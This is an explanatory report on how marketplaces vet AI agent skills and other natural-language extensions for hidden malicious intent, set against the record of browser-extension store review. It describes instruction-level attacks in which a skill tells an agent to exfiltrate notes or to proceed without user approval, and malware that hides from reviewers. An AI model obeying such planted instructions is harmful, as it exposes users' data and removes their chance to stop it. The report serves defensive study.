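# Screening AI agent skills and other natural-language extensions for hidden malicious intent

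## What is a natural-language extension, and what happens before a marketplace lists it?

A natural-language extension is a third-party package whose text changes what an AI system does. One kind, the agent skill, is a folder of written instructions for an AI agent, which is a large language model (LLM) that can open files, run commands and call online services on someone's behalf. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard two months later. OpenAI's and Google's coding agents also support it. Skills spread quickly, and *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) analysed 1.53 million of them in English alone. Many are distributed through marketplaces, which are public catalogues from which users or agents install extensions.

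Most of these packages seem to do roughly what their publishers promise, but a few have a purpose that their publishers don't disclose. To keep those out, a marketplace must find them among tens of thousands of others, largely by examining prose.

### A harmless skill from the inside

Suppose a publisher writes a skill named `meeting-minutes`. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official definition of the format, requires only a folder with a SKILL.md file, which starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions in any format. The description here reads "Turns rough meeting notes into minutes with action items. Use when the user asks for minutes." When the agent starts up, it gives the model the name and description of every installed skill, including this one. These take up about 100 tokens per skill, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

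Nothing else happens until a user pastes in some notes and asks for minutes. The model matches the request to the description, and the agent loads the rest of SKILL.md into the model's context, the text the model works from. The instructions are to list who attended, put each decision in one sentence, give every action item an owner and a deadline, and then run `check_dates.py`. That script, a few lines of ordinary code in the same folder, checks that no deadline falls on a weekend. The folder also holds a template for board meetings, which the agent doesn't load because this was not a board meeting.

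Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new hire. The comparison works well except for the scripts a skill can include. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Agent Skills*, the agent runs a script and passes only the output to the model, so the code never enters the context. This saves tokens, but it also means that the model following a skill may never see part of what the skill does.

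The script usually runs with the user's own privileges, though this depends on the product. In Anthropic's API, a service for developers, skills run in a sealed container with no network access. In Claude Code, which runs on the user's own computer, they have the same network access as any other program there. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that installation typically gives a skill the local user's full privileges, with little scrutiny and few requests for confirmation. With those privileges, a date-checker could open any file its user can open, and so could the agent if SKILL.md told it to. Anthropic advises people to use only skills they wrote themselves or got from Anthropic, which, taken literally, rules out every public marketplace. It also advises users to read every file in a skill and to treat installing one like installing software.

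### Tool descriptions and custom chatbots

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. A server, such as one run by a calendar company, sends the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a definition of its inputs. The model uses the descriptions to decide which tool to call, so a change of wording can change what the agent does. Tool descriptions are therefore natural-language extensions as well. But the code behind an MCP tool often runs on a machine that someone else manages, whereas a skill's code runs where the agent runs. The list of tools can also change over time. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification classifies tools as arbitrary code execution, and the protocol's rules for tools require client software to distrust a server's annotations about its tools unless the server is trustworthy.

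Custom chatbots, such as those in OpenAI's GPT Store, consist mainly of a publisher's instructions to a general-purpose chatbot. They run on the provider's servers, so a harmful one can mislead users or leak what they type, but it cannot directly access files on their computers. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 755,297 custom chatbots that found 2,051 in breach of policy, some for privacy leaks and some for harmful content. A skill lets its publisher both steer the model with text and run code on the user's machine.

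### Why text is hard to vet

In a code-level attack, a bundled program does the harm. Liu and colleagues reproduce a real case, a calculator skill whose arithmetic script also opened the user's machine to a remote attacker. In an instruction-level attack, the harm comes from text that the agent obeys, so there need not be a malicious program. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) point out in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* that the operating system never runs the harmful part of such a skill. The agent carries it out by following instructions, as it is designed to do.

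Most skills contain no programs, which are what antivirus companies have decades of practice checking. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues collected 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the marketplace of the open-source agent OpenClaw. Only about 10% came with code files, so for the rest a reviewer has little but text to go on.

Researchers have built defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail. These defences share the assumption that the user's request is an instruction, the web page is only data, and anything in the data that works like an instruction is suspect. Some detectors monitor a model's internal activity for signs that it has started following new instructions. Some training methods teach models to ignore instructions that appear in data. One design, CaMeL, divides the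 work between two models so that the one handling untrusted material never issues actions.

Etteib and colleagues argue that none of this carries over to skills, and the argument looks right. A skill consists of instructions from a stranger, which the agent has to follow for the skill to be useful. A malicious instruction has the same form and authority as the legitimate ones around it. They ranked the passages of each skill by how much attention a small language model gave them. In a test set with 21 malicious skills, the planted instruction ranked first in only 19% of them, but in the top ten in 95%. The ranking can therefore narrow a reviewer's search, but most passages on the resulting shortlist are innocent.

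The same instruction can also be harmless in one skill and malicious in another. Sanko and Tian studied lines in skills that loosen human oversight, for instance by telling an agent to proceed without approval, and found that 70.1% of them applied unconditionally. Such a line may spare a developer repeated confirmation prompts, but in a hostile skill it removes the user's last chance to stop a theft. Code can be ambiguous in the same way. Liu and colleagues note that a script that reads a computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords for online services, may be doing ordinary configuration or stealing.

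### Hidden intent and its neighbours

Hidden intent is an undisclosed purpose that the publisher built into an extension and that works against the user or the agent's task. Marketplaces and researchers find many skills that are dangerous but don't fit this definition.

The `meeting-minutes` skill would be a case of hidden intent if it kept its friendly description but also sent the notes to its publisher. If its date script left a copy of the notes in a folder that everyone on the machine can read, that would be a careless security flaw, which could do real damage that the publisher did not intend. If the description said that the skill e-mails the finished minutes to everyone who attended, the user would have knowingly agreed to a risky ability, since the skill would send mail from the user's account and confidential remarks might well reach the wrong people.

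Openly offensive tools, such as a skill its publisher advertises for taking over other people's accounts, are a separate category. The person installing one knows what it is for, and the victim is a third party. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans such tools from ClawHub, and a moderator can often recognise one from the listing alone. Etteib and colleagues scanned about 134,000 skills and confirmed 131 as malicious, 82 of which posed as benign. Including offensive tools raises the total from 131 to 211.

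Reviewers always have to infer intent. If an extension sends a copy of the user's notes to its publisher, the publisher might be stealing them or might have forgotten to remove crash-reporting code. Liu and colleagues, who also exclude accidental bugs, counted a skill as malicious only when two researchers had independently rated that at least "probable". According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub's main test is coherence, meaning that the name, summary, requested authority and actual content fit what users would reasonably expect. A powerful ability can pass if the publisher has disclosed it and it is proportionate to the stated purpose. Coherence is easier to check than intent and is a sensible proxy for it, but a loose one, because careless publishers also produce incoherent packages and a careful attacker can try to write a coherent one.

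### From upload to removal

ClawHub's procedure can serve as an example of the general one. To publish `meeting-minutes`, its developer uploads the folder with a version number and a note of changes. The server first checks that the account may publish under the chosen name, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing*. Each upload then creates a record that OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* calls "immutable", so a correction requires a new version.

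Automated scans follow. Static analysis inspects the files without running them and looks for patterns such as access to stored passwords. VirusTotal, a service that pools about seventy antivirus engines, compares bundled files with known malware. SkillSpector, a scanner from Nvidia, combines fixed rules with an LLM to find risky instructions and excessive demands for authority. ClawHub's own scanner, ClawScan, is an LLM reviewer, meaning that a language model reads the extension and judges it. It also takes in the other scanners' results and the publisher's metadata, then issues one verdict: clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts that Koc and colleagues collected. They found that the scanners feeding ClawScan seldom flag the same skills, and that none of them fully observes what an agent does when it runs a skill. Sandbox analysis, which runs an extension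 in an isolated environment and records its behaviour, would come closer to observing this.

If the verdict is clean, the skill gets a public page showing its owner, latest version, required permissions and scan status, and users or their agents can install it. Updates also come through the marketplace. The update command compares the installed files with the fingerprints of known versions. Unless the user has pinned the skill to one exact version, the command fetches the new one, so OpenClaw will eventually replace the version the user originally chose.

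After a skill is listed, users can report it as suspicious, and moderators can hide the listing, hold back the publisher's future releases or ban the account. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* allows a publisher whose release was judged malicious to download the stored scan results, fix the skill and resubmit it under a higher version number. Honest publishers need this procedure to clear false alarms, but it also gives dishonest publishers access to the scan results.

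### Marketplaces that host and marketplaces that index

ClawHub hosts skills, meaning it stores the files that it scans and distributes. Other marketplaces only index skills, with links to the publishers' files on GitHub, a code-sharing site. *Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) puts Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory in this second group.

An index may have no submission step. skills.sh lists every public skill that people install through its command-line tool, which suggests that a skill can be installed before it is listed. Vercel, which runs the site, has three outside security firms audit the catalogue. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, a skill flagged as malicious no longer appears in search results or rankings, and a user who goes directly to its page sees a warning before installing. The index does not control the publisher's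 repository, so removing a link does not delete the file. Files can also disappear from repositories while the skills are still listed. When Holzbauer and colleagues tried to fetch the skills behind marketplace listings, 21,800 were no longer in their repositories. Two other indexes, skillsmp.com and skills.rest, had no central vetting when Liu and colleagues crawled them.

| Marketplace | Type | Skills | Date | Source |
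|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | hosts | 67,453 | 31 May 2026 | Koc and colleagues |
| Skills.sh | indexes | 86,800 | 9 March 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| SkillsDirectory | indexes | 36,109 | 9 March 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| skillsmp.com | indexes | 73,193 | January 2026 | Liu and colleagues |
| skills.rest | indexes | 25,187 | January 2026 | Liu and colleagues |

These figures go out of date quickly. ClawHub had 18,412 skills on 9 March and more than tripled in the next twelve weeks. Adding the rows together would overstate the total, because the catalogues overlap. Only 3,923 of the 17,611 skills that Holzbauer and colleagues retrieved through SkillsDirectory were new to their collection. Some publishers also list many skills. In the sample of 6,309 moderately popular listings used in *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), publishers averaged 4.1 listings on skillsmp.com and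 1.7 on ClawHub, so one bad publisher can noticeably shift a marketplace's figures.

### Measuring a reviewer

Recall is the share of malicious items that a reviewer flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that the reviewer flags. The base rate is the share of all items in a marketplace that are malicious. Arithmetic ties the four together:

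precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When the base rate is tiny, the second term makes up most of the denominator. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, a base rate of about 0.16%. On that collection, a reviewer with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 141 of the 157 malicious skills and wrongly flag 982 of the 98,223 others. Precision would be about 13%, so roughly seven in eight warnings would be false. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the ceiling that Etteib and colleagues set for one version of their detector, precision would fall below 3%.

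The count of 157 is probably too low, because Liu and colleagues ran only the 4,287 skills that had already matched a suspicious pattern. If the true number were ten times as high, the same hypothetical reviewer, with its 1% false-positive rate, would reach a precision of 59%.

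## How well do browser-extension stores catch malware at review?

Browser extensions raised much the same problem years before skills did. An extension is a third-party program that adds a feature to a browser, such as blocking advertisements or checking grammar. Many extensions can read and change the pages a user visits, so a malicious one can record browsing history or steal a login. The Chrome Web Store, which opened in 2011, is the main source of extensions for Google's Chrome browser. Google hosts the files, reviews every submission and can remotely disable extensions that people have already installed. An index such as skills.sh has much less control, so Google's record suggests how well review can work under fairly good conditions.

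### WebEval and the few that escaped

*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) reports a measured detection rate for the Chrome Web Store and describes WebEval, the system Google built to find malicious extensions there. WebEval combined automated analysis of each extension with the developer's reputation and the judgement of human experts. Automation can cover every upload. Reputation helps when the code is ambiguous, because the same code is more worrying from a publisher with a bad history. The experts can deal with tricks that are new to the software.

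Over three years, the team detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all the extensions developers submitted. WebEval caught 96.5% of malicious extensions, and Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation. Fewer than 100 malicious extensions escaped immediate detection, but they infected over 50 million Chrome users.

The average malicious extension that Google missed therefore reached more than half a million people. Recall counts every malicious extension equally, but the harm depends on how many people install each one and how long they keep it. A reviewer that missed twice as many extensions, all of them unpopular, would have protected users better. An extension that Google removes after 25 minutes has hardly any users, while one that gets through can gain users from its page in an official store until somebody notices. Google missed about 1% as many malicious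 extensions as it detected, but those it missed probably did most of the damage.

Any recall figure also leaves out malware that nobody finds. The 10% is a share of submissions, and most malicious submissions never became established listings. That figure isn't comparable to the 0.16% of skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, because they examined skills that marketplaces had already listed.

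Jagpal and colleagues found that the criminals behind malicious extensions made money more from web traffic and user tracking than from spam or bank theft. This probably makes review harder, because many legitimate extensions also handle web traffic.

### How Google reviews an extension today

Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024) describes two stages of review before publication. Machine-learning systems first check each extension for suspicious behaviour and possible policy violations. An employee then looks at its images, description and public policies. Google examines the code more thoroughly only if the results of these stages call for it, so a person may not study every extension's code.

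According to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, new developers, new extensions, requests for dangerous permissions and large code changes attract closer attention. A permission is a power that an extension must declare in advance, such as access to every website the user visits. Google also bans obfuscated code, which is code that a developer has deliberately made hard to read.

When reviewers find an ordinary violation, Google tells the developer which policy the extension broke, and the developer can fix it and resubmit. When they find malware, Google removes the extension from the store, disables it on every user's device, and deliberately gives the developer no details. ClawHub, by contrast, shares its scan results even when it finds malware. Developers whom Google wrongly accuses can appeal, but they must do so without knowing exactly what they are supposed to have done. Withholding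 the details does avoid telling attackers how Google detected them.

Google says this process stops the overwhelming majority of bad extensions. Its evidence is that in 2024 less than 1% of all installs from the store "were found to include malware". However, outside researchers have counted the problem differently and reported very large numbers.

### A year in the store

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) examines records of 10,426 extensions that Google removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023. The records come from ChromeStats, an independent archive that copies the store's public information once a day. Google removed these extensions an average of 380 days after their last update. The slowest case was TeleApp. Its developer last updated it in December 2013, and Google found malware in it eight and a half years later, in June 2022.

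Hsu and colleagues found that malware stayed in the store for a mean of 380 days, while an earlier study found that half of it was removed within 25 minutes. Changes in review between the two studies may explain part of the gap, but the studies also measured different things. The 25-minute median covers all the malware that Google detected, including what it caught almost at once. Hsu and colleagues relied on an archive updated once a day, which would miss most extensions removed within minutes, so they mainly measured malware that had survived longer. They also reported a mean, which a few very old cases like TeleApp can raise. Both figures could therefore be true of the same store in the same year.

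Hsu and colleagues found that the malicious extensions that got through review had a combined 280 million users, counting each extension's users at the time of its removal. This total counts a person with two such extensions twice, so the number of different people must be lower. A quarter of the malicious extensions had more than 5,000 users each, while three-quarters of the benign ones had no more than about 220.

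Google's "less than 1%" and the 280 million measure different things. Google divided malicious installs by all installs, which gives roughly the chance that a given install was bad. Hsu and colleagues added up users over nearly three years, which gives the scale of the exposure. Even a rate just below 1% would allow almost ten million installs with malware for every billion installs. Popular extensions from well-known companies also account for many installs, so they can keep the percentage low even if review handles obscure new extensions badly.

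Google published its figure in June 2024, so it covered less than half a year and could include only malware that Google had already recognised. If malware still took about a year to remove, much of the malware people installed that spring would not yet have been counted. Neither figure measures recall, because both depend on Google's own decisions about what is malware and omit any that it never recognised.

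User ratings did little to reveal the malicious extensions that review missed. Just over half of the malicious extensions had no ratings, and the rest had a median rating of 4.997 out of 5, compared with 5 for benign ones. Hsu and colleagues suggest that users don't know these extensions are dangerous, which makes sense if the advertised feature works.

Permissions were a better clue, though an imperfect one. Malicious extensions requested a median of four of the browser's special functions, compared with one for benign extensions. But requests for access to all websites, which trigger a more thorough review, were among the most common requests from benign extensions and not from malicious ones. Hsu and colleagues suspect that malicious developers avoid such requests to escape the extra scrutiny, which would make the absence of a request weaker evidence that an extension is safe.

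### Copies of what Google had already removed

Some of the malware that stayed in the store should have been easier to find, because it closely resembled extensions Google had already removed. Hsu and colleagues describe nine screenshot extensions that shared an identical background script, the code an extension runs out of the user's view. Google removed three of them for policy violations, on 20 January, 11 February and 17 March 2023, although none of the three had changed in the meantime. A simple code comparison could have sent all nine to a reviewer on 20 January.

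In *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) looked for this pattern across the whole store. They downloaded 366,617 extensions over four years, and the labels Google attaches to removed ones. By March 2024, 52% of the extensions were gone from the store. Google had taken down 79% of those, or about two-fifths of the whole collection, for malware or other violations.

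To find lookalikes, the researchers built a tool called SimExt. It first records what each extension declares about itself and which browser functions its code uses, by reading the code and running it in a sandbox. It turns this record into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for extensions with similar behaviour. Finally, it groups the extensions and picks out those still in the store that are extremely similar to ones Google has removed.

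SimExt picked out 17,021 published extensions. According to Moreno and colleagues, 86% of the infringing extensions were republications, identical or nearly identical to something Google had already taken down. About 11% of those still in the store came from publishers who had already had extensions removed, even though repeated violations lead to suspension under Google's policies. In an extreme case, Hsu and colleagues had found a developer with 1,041 extensions removed for malware and another 434 still listed.

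These 17,021 extensions are only suspected of breaking the store's rules, and most are probably not spyware. Moreno and colleagues use "infringing" for any breach of those rules, which include bans on spam and on extensions that do almost nothing. In the largest groups, 83% of the extensions only replaced the new-tab page. The researchers checked 180 suspected extensions by hand, confirmed a violation in each and reported them to Google. But they chose which ones to report, so the 180 can't be used to estimate how often SimExt is right.

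Harmless extensions can also resemble malware. Thieves copy the code of MetaMask, a well-known cryptocurrency wallet, and a store that removed everything resembling the copies would remove the original. Hsu and colleagues found a malicious wallet extension with the same code as a benign one, which lacked two permissions that the harmful part of the code needed to run. Stores should therefore review matching extensions again rather than remove them automatically.

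The method would need some changes to work on skills. SimExt ignores an extension's name and description, because they are unreliable evidence of what it does and an attacker could use them to fool the tool. A tool for skills would have to compare the text itself. That is harder, because two skills can give an agent the same instruction in different words, whereas programs that do the same thing often have to call the same browser functions. Exact and near-exact copies would still be easy to catch.

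Ordinary antivirus software did badly on malicious extensions. Moreno and colleagues searched VirusTotal, the service that also checks files for ClawHub, for 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware. VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them. It had records of another 3% but no detections, and its engines had flagged only about 1%. That 1% is not a fair measure of the engines' recall, because nobody had submitted most of the files, but the engines had also missed most of the files they had scanned. A clean result from VirusTotal is therefore weak evidence that a browser extension is safe.

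### A classifier that worked in the laboratory

A store might do better by training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell malicious extensions from benign ones. In *It's not Easy*, Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues (2025) tried this with 7,140 extensions that Google had removed as malware and 63,598 that they treated as benign. They built three classifiers, one using source code, one using metadata and one combining the two. They trained the classifiers on a random 80% of the extensions and tested them on the remaining 20%.

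The classifiers were right 98% of the time, with a false-positive rate below 2%, and took about a second per extension. The 98% is a little less impressive than it sounds, since calling every extension in this collection benign would have been right 90% of the time. It was still a strong result, and the researchers thought it was good enough to justify using the classifiers in practice.

They then ran the classifiers on 35,462 extensions published or updated in 2023, without knowing which were malicious. The classifiers flagged over 1,000. The researchers examined about a fifth of these by hand and could confirm only 68 as malicious, about a third of those they checked. All 68 had passed Google's review, and together they had more than 13 million users, so the search was worthwhile. But a store that automatically removed every flagged extension would have removed many harmless ones.

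Rosenzweig and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to concept drift, which here means that the features that distinguish malware from harmless extensions change over time. For example, attackers move to new schemes, honest developers adopt new tools, and Google changes its rules for building extensions. A feature that once pointed to malware may become common in harmless extensions, and new malware may not resemble anything in the classifier's training data.

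The researchers also simulated how their classifiers would have performed over four years as new extensions appeared, and the results confirmed a strong drift. This is better evidence than the false alarms alone, which could occur without drift. Malware is rare in the store, and a false-positive rate just under 2% would by itself produce up to 700 false alarms among 35,462 extensions, about as many as the manual check implies.

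The random split in the laboratory test hides this effect because it mixes old and new extensions in both training and testing. It can also make the task too easy when extensions with matching code end up in both sets, because a classifier can then score well by recognising copies. Hsu and colleagues found two groups of 863 malicious or rule-breaking extensions with matching code. A fairer test would train on older extensions and test only on newer ones, because a store has to judge new extensions using what it knows from past ones.

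The labels were also imperfect. Rosenzweig and colleagues labeled an extension benign if it was last updated before 2023 and was still in the store in November 2023. They reasoned that few malicious extensions would remain in this group, because malware takes 380 days on average to be found. That works well for older extensions, but a version released in December 2022 had been in the store for only eleven months. The classifiers may therefore have learned from a few malicious extensions labeled benign.

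The classifiers were also not tested against attackers trying to evade them, and the researchers say they did not design them to withstand targeted evasion. Even without it, drift reduced the classifiers' performance. A store would have to keep retraining them with fresh labels, which arrive about a year late.

### Removed from Chrome, still available on Edge

Microsoft's Edge browser shares most of its technology with Chrome, so a developer can offer nearly the same extension in both Microsoft's and Google's stores. The two companies review extensions separately. In *Two Heads are Better Than One* (2026), Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass studied what happens on Edge after Google removes an extension for malware.

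The study started from 6,000 pairs of Chrome and Edge extensions that ChromeStats had matched by name, developer and description. In 63 of these pairs, Google had removed the Chrome version for malware and not reinstated it. Of the 63 Edge versions, 26 were no longer in Microsoft's store, but 37 were still available. Some of those 37 may have been harmless, since the two versions of an extension can differ.

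The researchers therefore compared the structure of the code, ignoring superficial differences such as the names of variables. When an Edge version was nearly identical to a Chrome version that Google had removed, they read the code, installed the extension and tried to trigger the bad behaviour. They confirmed that 13 Edge extensions were malicious, 11 of which were still available when the study period ended in March 2025. Those 11 had almost 134,000 users and had stayed in Microsoft's store for an average of 551 days after Google removed their counterparts.

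One was a free screen recorder advertised to "privacy-conscious users". Every two days it sent the browser's Facebook cookies, which can keep a person logged in, to an outside server. Google removed the Chrome version in August 2024. The Edge version remained for more than a year, and its developer updated it twice soon after the Chrome removal.

In December 2025 Chaudhry and colleagues reported seven extensions that were still malicious and available. Within a day Microsoft had confirmed and removed five of them. Microsoft's reviewers could evidently recognise this malware once it was reported, and they could have learned of it a year or more earlier from Google's public removal labels. Skill marketplaces could likewise learn from one another's removals, especially as their catalogues overlap.

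The true number on Edge is probably higher, because the matching depends on details that developers can change. On Chrome, 20% of malicious extensions had changed their developer name at some point, compared with 11% of all extensions.

The study also casts some doubt on Google's malware labels, which nearly all of this research treats as correct. In seven pairs, the researchers could not find conclusively malicious behaviour in Chrome versions that Google had removed for malware. Some of these versions tracked how people used their browsers, which is invasive but could have an innocent explanation. Another 104 extensions returned to Chrome's store after being removed for malware. Google may have corrected mistakes in some of these cases, or the developers may have removed the offending code. There is no public reason for 72% of removed Chrome extensions, and Microsoft and Mozilla, Firefox's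 maker, publish no reasons for removals from their stores.

### Review in 2025 and 2026

Google's "less than 1%" from June 2024 seems to be its latest official malware figure, and the other stores offer no better one. In its transparency report, Mozilla (2024) says it has no accuracy figures for its automated tools because they only flag risky add-ons, and people make all the moderation decisions. This reasoning is odd, because human verdicts on flagged add-ons are what one would need to calculate the tools' precision.

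The same report shows that little of what users send in can help reviewers find malware. Mozilla received 131,224 user reports about add-ons in the ten and a half months it covers. More than half were complaints that an add-on didn't work, broke websites or slowed Firefox down. Mozilla queued about a third of all reports for human review and used the rest only as a rough signal of what to look at first.

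Outsiders keep finding large numbers of bad extensions in Chrome's store. ThaiCERT's *Over 300 Chrome Extensions Found Secretly Harvesting User Data* (February 2026) reported that researchers had found more than 300 that spied on users or stole data, with over 37.4 million downloads in total. At least 153 of them began sending out browsing history and search queries as soon as they were installed. Delayed activation can't explain why review missed those, unless a later update added the behaviour.

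In April, Benz (2026) told developers in *PSA*, on behalf of Google's extension store team, that a surge in new extensions was delaying reviews. Some developers replied that they had been waiting for more than three weeks, and several blamed AI coding tools for the surge. They asked Google to prioritise updates to established extensions. That would get urgent fixes to users sooner, but it would also speed up reviews for an attacker who had taken over a popular extension. Another developer asked to see each extension's place in the queue. Oliver Dunk, who works with extension developers at Google, answered that this could show bad actors how long reviewers spent on their submissions.

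By August, Google had brought review back to its expected levels, according to *Chrome Web Store updates* (Bay, 2026). Google also introduced a default limit of two published extensions per account, with higher limits for publishers whose extensions are good and widely used. Bay presents the limit as a way to maintain quality and cope with the volume. It could also hinder the mass publishing that Hsu and colleagues documented when they found that 30 developers had each had more than 100 extensions removed for malware. However, accounts that already had more than two extensions can keep them, and most publishers who ask for a higher limit will get an immediate answer.

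## How do approved extensions and apps become malicious later?

Even a perfect review would cover only the version of an extension that the developer submitted. An approved extension can become harmful afterwards in four main ways. The package may already contain malicious code that stays dormant until some time has passed or some condition is met. The publisher may release a malicious update. The publisher may leave the package the same but change a server it relies on. Or someone else may take control of the extension by buying it or hijacking the publisher's account.

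One attack can combine several of these routes. A new owner, for example, must still send an update or change a server to do any harm. *DarkSpectre*, published by the security company Koi in December 2025, describes an extension that did nothing suspicious for three days and then fetched malicious code from a server. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because they leave evidence in different places and at different times.

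### Code that stays dormant

*FV8* (Pantelaios and Kapravelos, 2024) describes an extension that started tracking its users only after about a day. A sandbox that runs each extension for a minute or two would record nothing unusual. The paper's tool for exposing such code, also called FV8, is a modified version of V8, the part of Chrome that runs extensions' JavaScript.

Normally V8 runs a conditional piece of code only if its condition is true. FV8 checks each of these pieces for functions that can load more code, such as a script from another website, and runs any piece that contains one, whether or not the condition is true. This technique is called forced execution. FV8 treats any newly loaded script the same way, and in one case it followed a chain of eight scripts, each loading the next. Because it ignores the condition, it works equally well on a timer, a check of the user's country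 or a test for whether a real person is clicking the mouse.

FV8 detected at least one evasion technique in 164 (82%) of 200 extensions already known to be malicious. The share among all malicious submissions is probably lower, because evasive code is more likely to get past review. Security companies had discovered most of the 200, and almost all had been in the Chrome Web Store, so they had already passed review. The figure was only 14.6% for 9,899 malicious packages from npm, a public collection of JavaScript code for programmers.

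Forced execution fails when the decisive part of the attack is outside the extension. If the attacker's server decides whether to send the harmful code, the extension contains no condition to force. FV8 also can't run code that is no longer online. In a test on 500 malicious and 500 popular benign extensions, it flagged 420 of the malicious ones (84% recall), and the researchers attribute the misses to outside code that had become unavailable. FV8 can also miss harmful code outside the piece it forces. To find some of these cases, the researchers added a second step that groups extensions by the kinds of checks they make.

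A forced path also doesn't show what its author intended. In the test on 1,000 extensions, 97% of the flagged items were malicious. But when the researchers ran FV8 on 39,592 extensions from the store, it flagged 423, and they could confirm only 82 (about 19%) as malicious. Most of that drop is expected when malware is rare. About 60% of the false alarms came from timers with no connection to outside code, since harmless programs often use delays too. Checking all 423 by hand takes an expert about 106 hours.

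The second step added 28 malicious extensions, for a total of 110 with about two million users. The researchers reported them all to Google, and two months later 69 were gone from the store.

A marketplace could use much the same method to force the scripts inside agent skills to run. The method wouldn't work on the written instructions, because no engine executes them, but a reviewer can read a conditional instruction without triggering it.

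### ShadyPanda's five clean years

Browsers install extension updates automatically, which gets security fixes to users quickly but also lets a publisher replace the code in hundreds of thousands of browsers at once. The browser asks for consent if the new version needs more permissions, but *You've Changed* (Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos, 2020) notes that a developer can avoid this request by asking for more permissions than necessary at the start.

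In *4.3 Million Browsers Infected* (December 2025), Koi describes a group it calls ShadyPanda that used updates in this way. Three of the group's extensions date from 2018 and 2019. One was Clean Master, a tool for clearing a browser's stored files, which gained more than 200,000 installs. It operated legitimately for about five years, and Google gave it "Featured" and "Verified" status.

Meanwhile, the group made money in cruder ways. In 2023 it published 145 wallpaper and productivity extensions, 20 for Chrome and 125 for Edge, that secretly claimed a commission when users shopped on sites such as Amazon. In early 2024 it moved on to extensions that redirected people's searches and recorded what they typed. The stores removed those within weeks or months.

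In mid-2024, the group sent a malicious update to Clean Master and four other extensions, which together had more than 300,000 installs. Every infected browser then contacted a server once an hour, and downloaded and ran whatever code was there. The code that Koi examined recorded each website the user visited. It switched to harmless behaviour if anyone opened the browser's developer tools, as a researcher probably would. After this update, the group could change its attack every hour without submitting anything more to the stores.

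Only about 300,000 of the 4.3 million users Koi counts had one of these five extensions. The other four million installs were of five Edge extensions that the same publisher launched around 2023. The largest, a new-tab page called WeTab, had three million installs and sent browsing histories, searches and mouse clicks to servers in China. Koi calls two of the Edge extensions comprehensive spyware but doesn't describe a clean period or a later update that made them malicious, so they may be failures of initial review. Malwarebytes' *“Sleeper” browser extensions woke up as spyware on 4 million devices* (2025) attributes years of normal behaviour to both groups. The Hacker News (2025) adds that the attackers may have inflated the download counts to make the extensions look more legitimate.

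Koi's researchers found the group by tracking odd behaviour in several extensions, according to CyberInsider. They connected the phases through shared servers, similar code signing and the same methods of disguising code. By the time they published, the malicious update was well over a year old. Microsoft later said it had removed all the extensions Koi identified, according to BGR's *Cyberhackers Just Turned 150 Browser Extensions Into Viruses*.

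In its follow-up four weeks later, Koi traced two web domains that supplied harmless features of the extensions, such as weather widgets, to more than 100 further extensions. This raised its estimate to 5.6 million users. Koi counted nine of the new extensions as actively malicious. It called more than 85 others "dormant sleepers" because their code was clean but it expected the group to make them malicious later. Since this is a prediction about the publisher, a store could hardly label such extensions malware, but it would have good reason to hold back their updates until somebody had read them.

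Google reviews updates as well as new extensions, and looks more closely at large code changes. Koi, which sells software for monitoring extensions, therefore goes too far in Google's case when it concludes that stores review extensions at submission and don't watch what happens after approval. Malwarebytes claims only that updates get less attention than new extensions. Google still let through an update in mid-2024 that gave strangers control of the browser.

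### Comparing each version with the last

A malicious update leaves useful evidence because a store can compare the new version with the one it approved. Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos built a detection system on this idea. They collected 922,684 versions of 209,653 Chrome extensions, published between 2014 and 2020.

The system needs known examples of extensions that turned malicious, so the researchers searched user reviews for extensions whose good ratings had suddenly fallen and whose comments included words such as "adware" or "spyware". They required both signs because a drop in ratings often meant only that an update had broken something, and angry users sometimes wrote "scam" about an extension that merely disappointed them. The method also required at least 50 rated comments, which only 2,256 extensions had. After further filtering, the researchers spent about two months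 reading code changes in 200 candidates and confirmed 45 as malicious.

For each of the 45, they isolated the code that the malicious version had added and recorded which of 55 sensitive functions it used, such as those for reading cookies or inserting a script into a web page. They did the same for all the other updates in their collection, then used a clustering program to group updates that had added nearly the same functions. An extension from an unrelated developer became a suspect if its update fell into the same group as one of the 45.

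This led to 145 suspects, and the researchers confirmed 143 of them as malicious. They report a false-positive rate of 1.4%, but they divided the two mistakes by the number of flagged extensions instead of the number of benign ones. They actually measured a precision of 98.6%, which is still excellent. Of the 143 malicious extensions, 64 were still in the store, with almost 2.5 million users.

Only nine of the 143 had comments from real users that suggested anything suspicious, so user complaints would have exposed very few of them without the comparison. One extension had more than 800,000 users but only six ratings. Malicious versions stayed online for 99 days on average. The store removed some within a week, but those that were still up after the first week could last for months.

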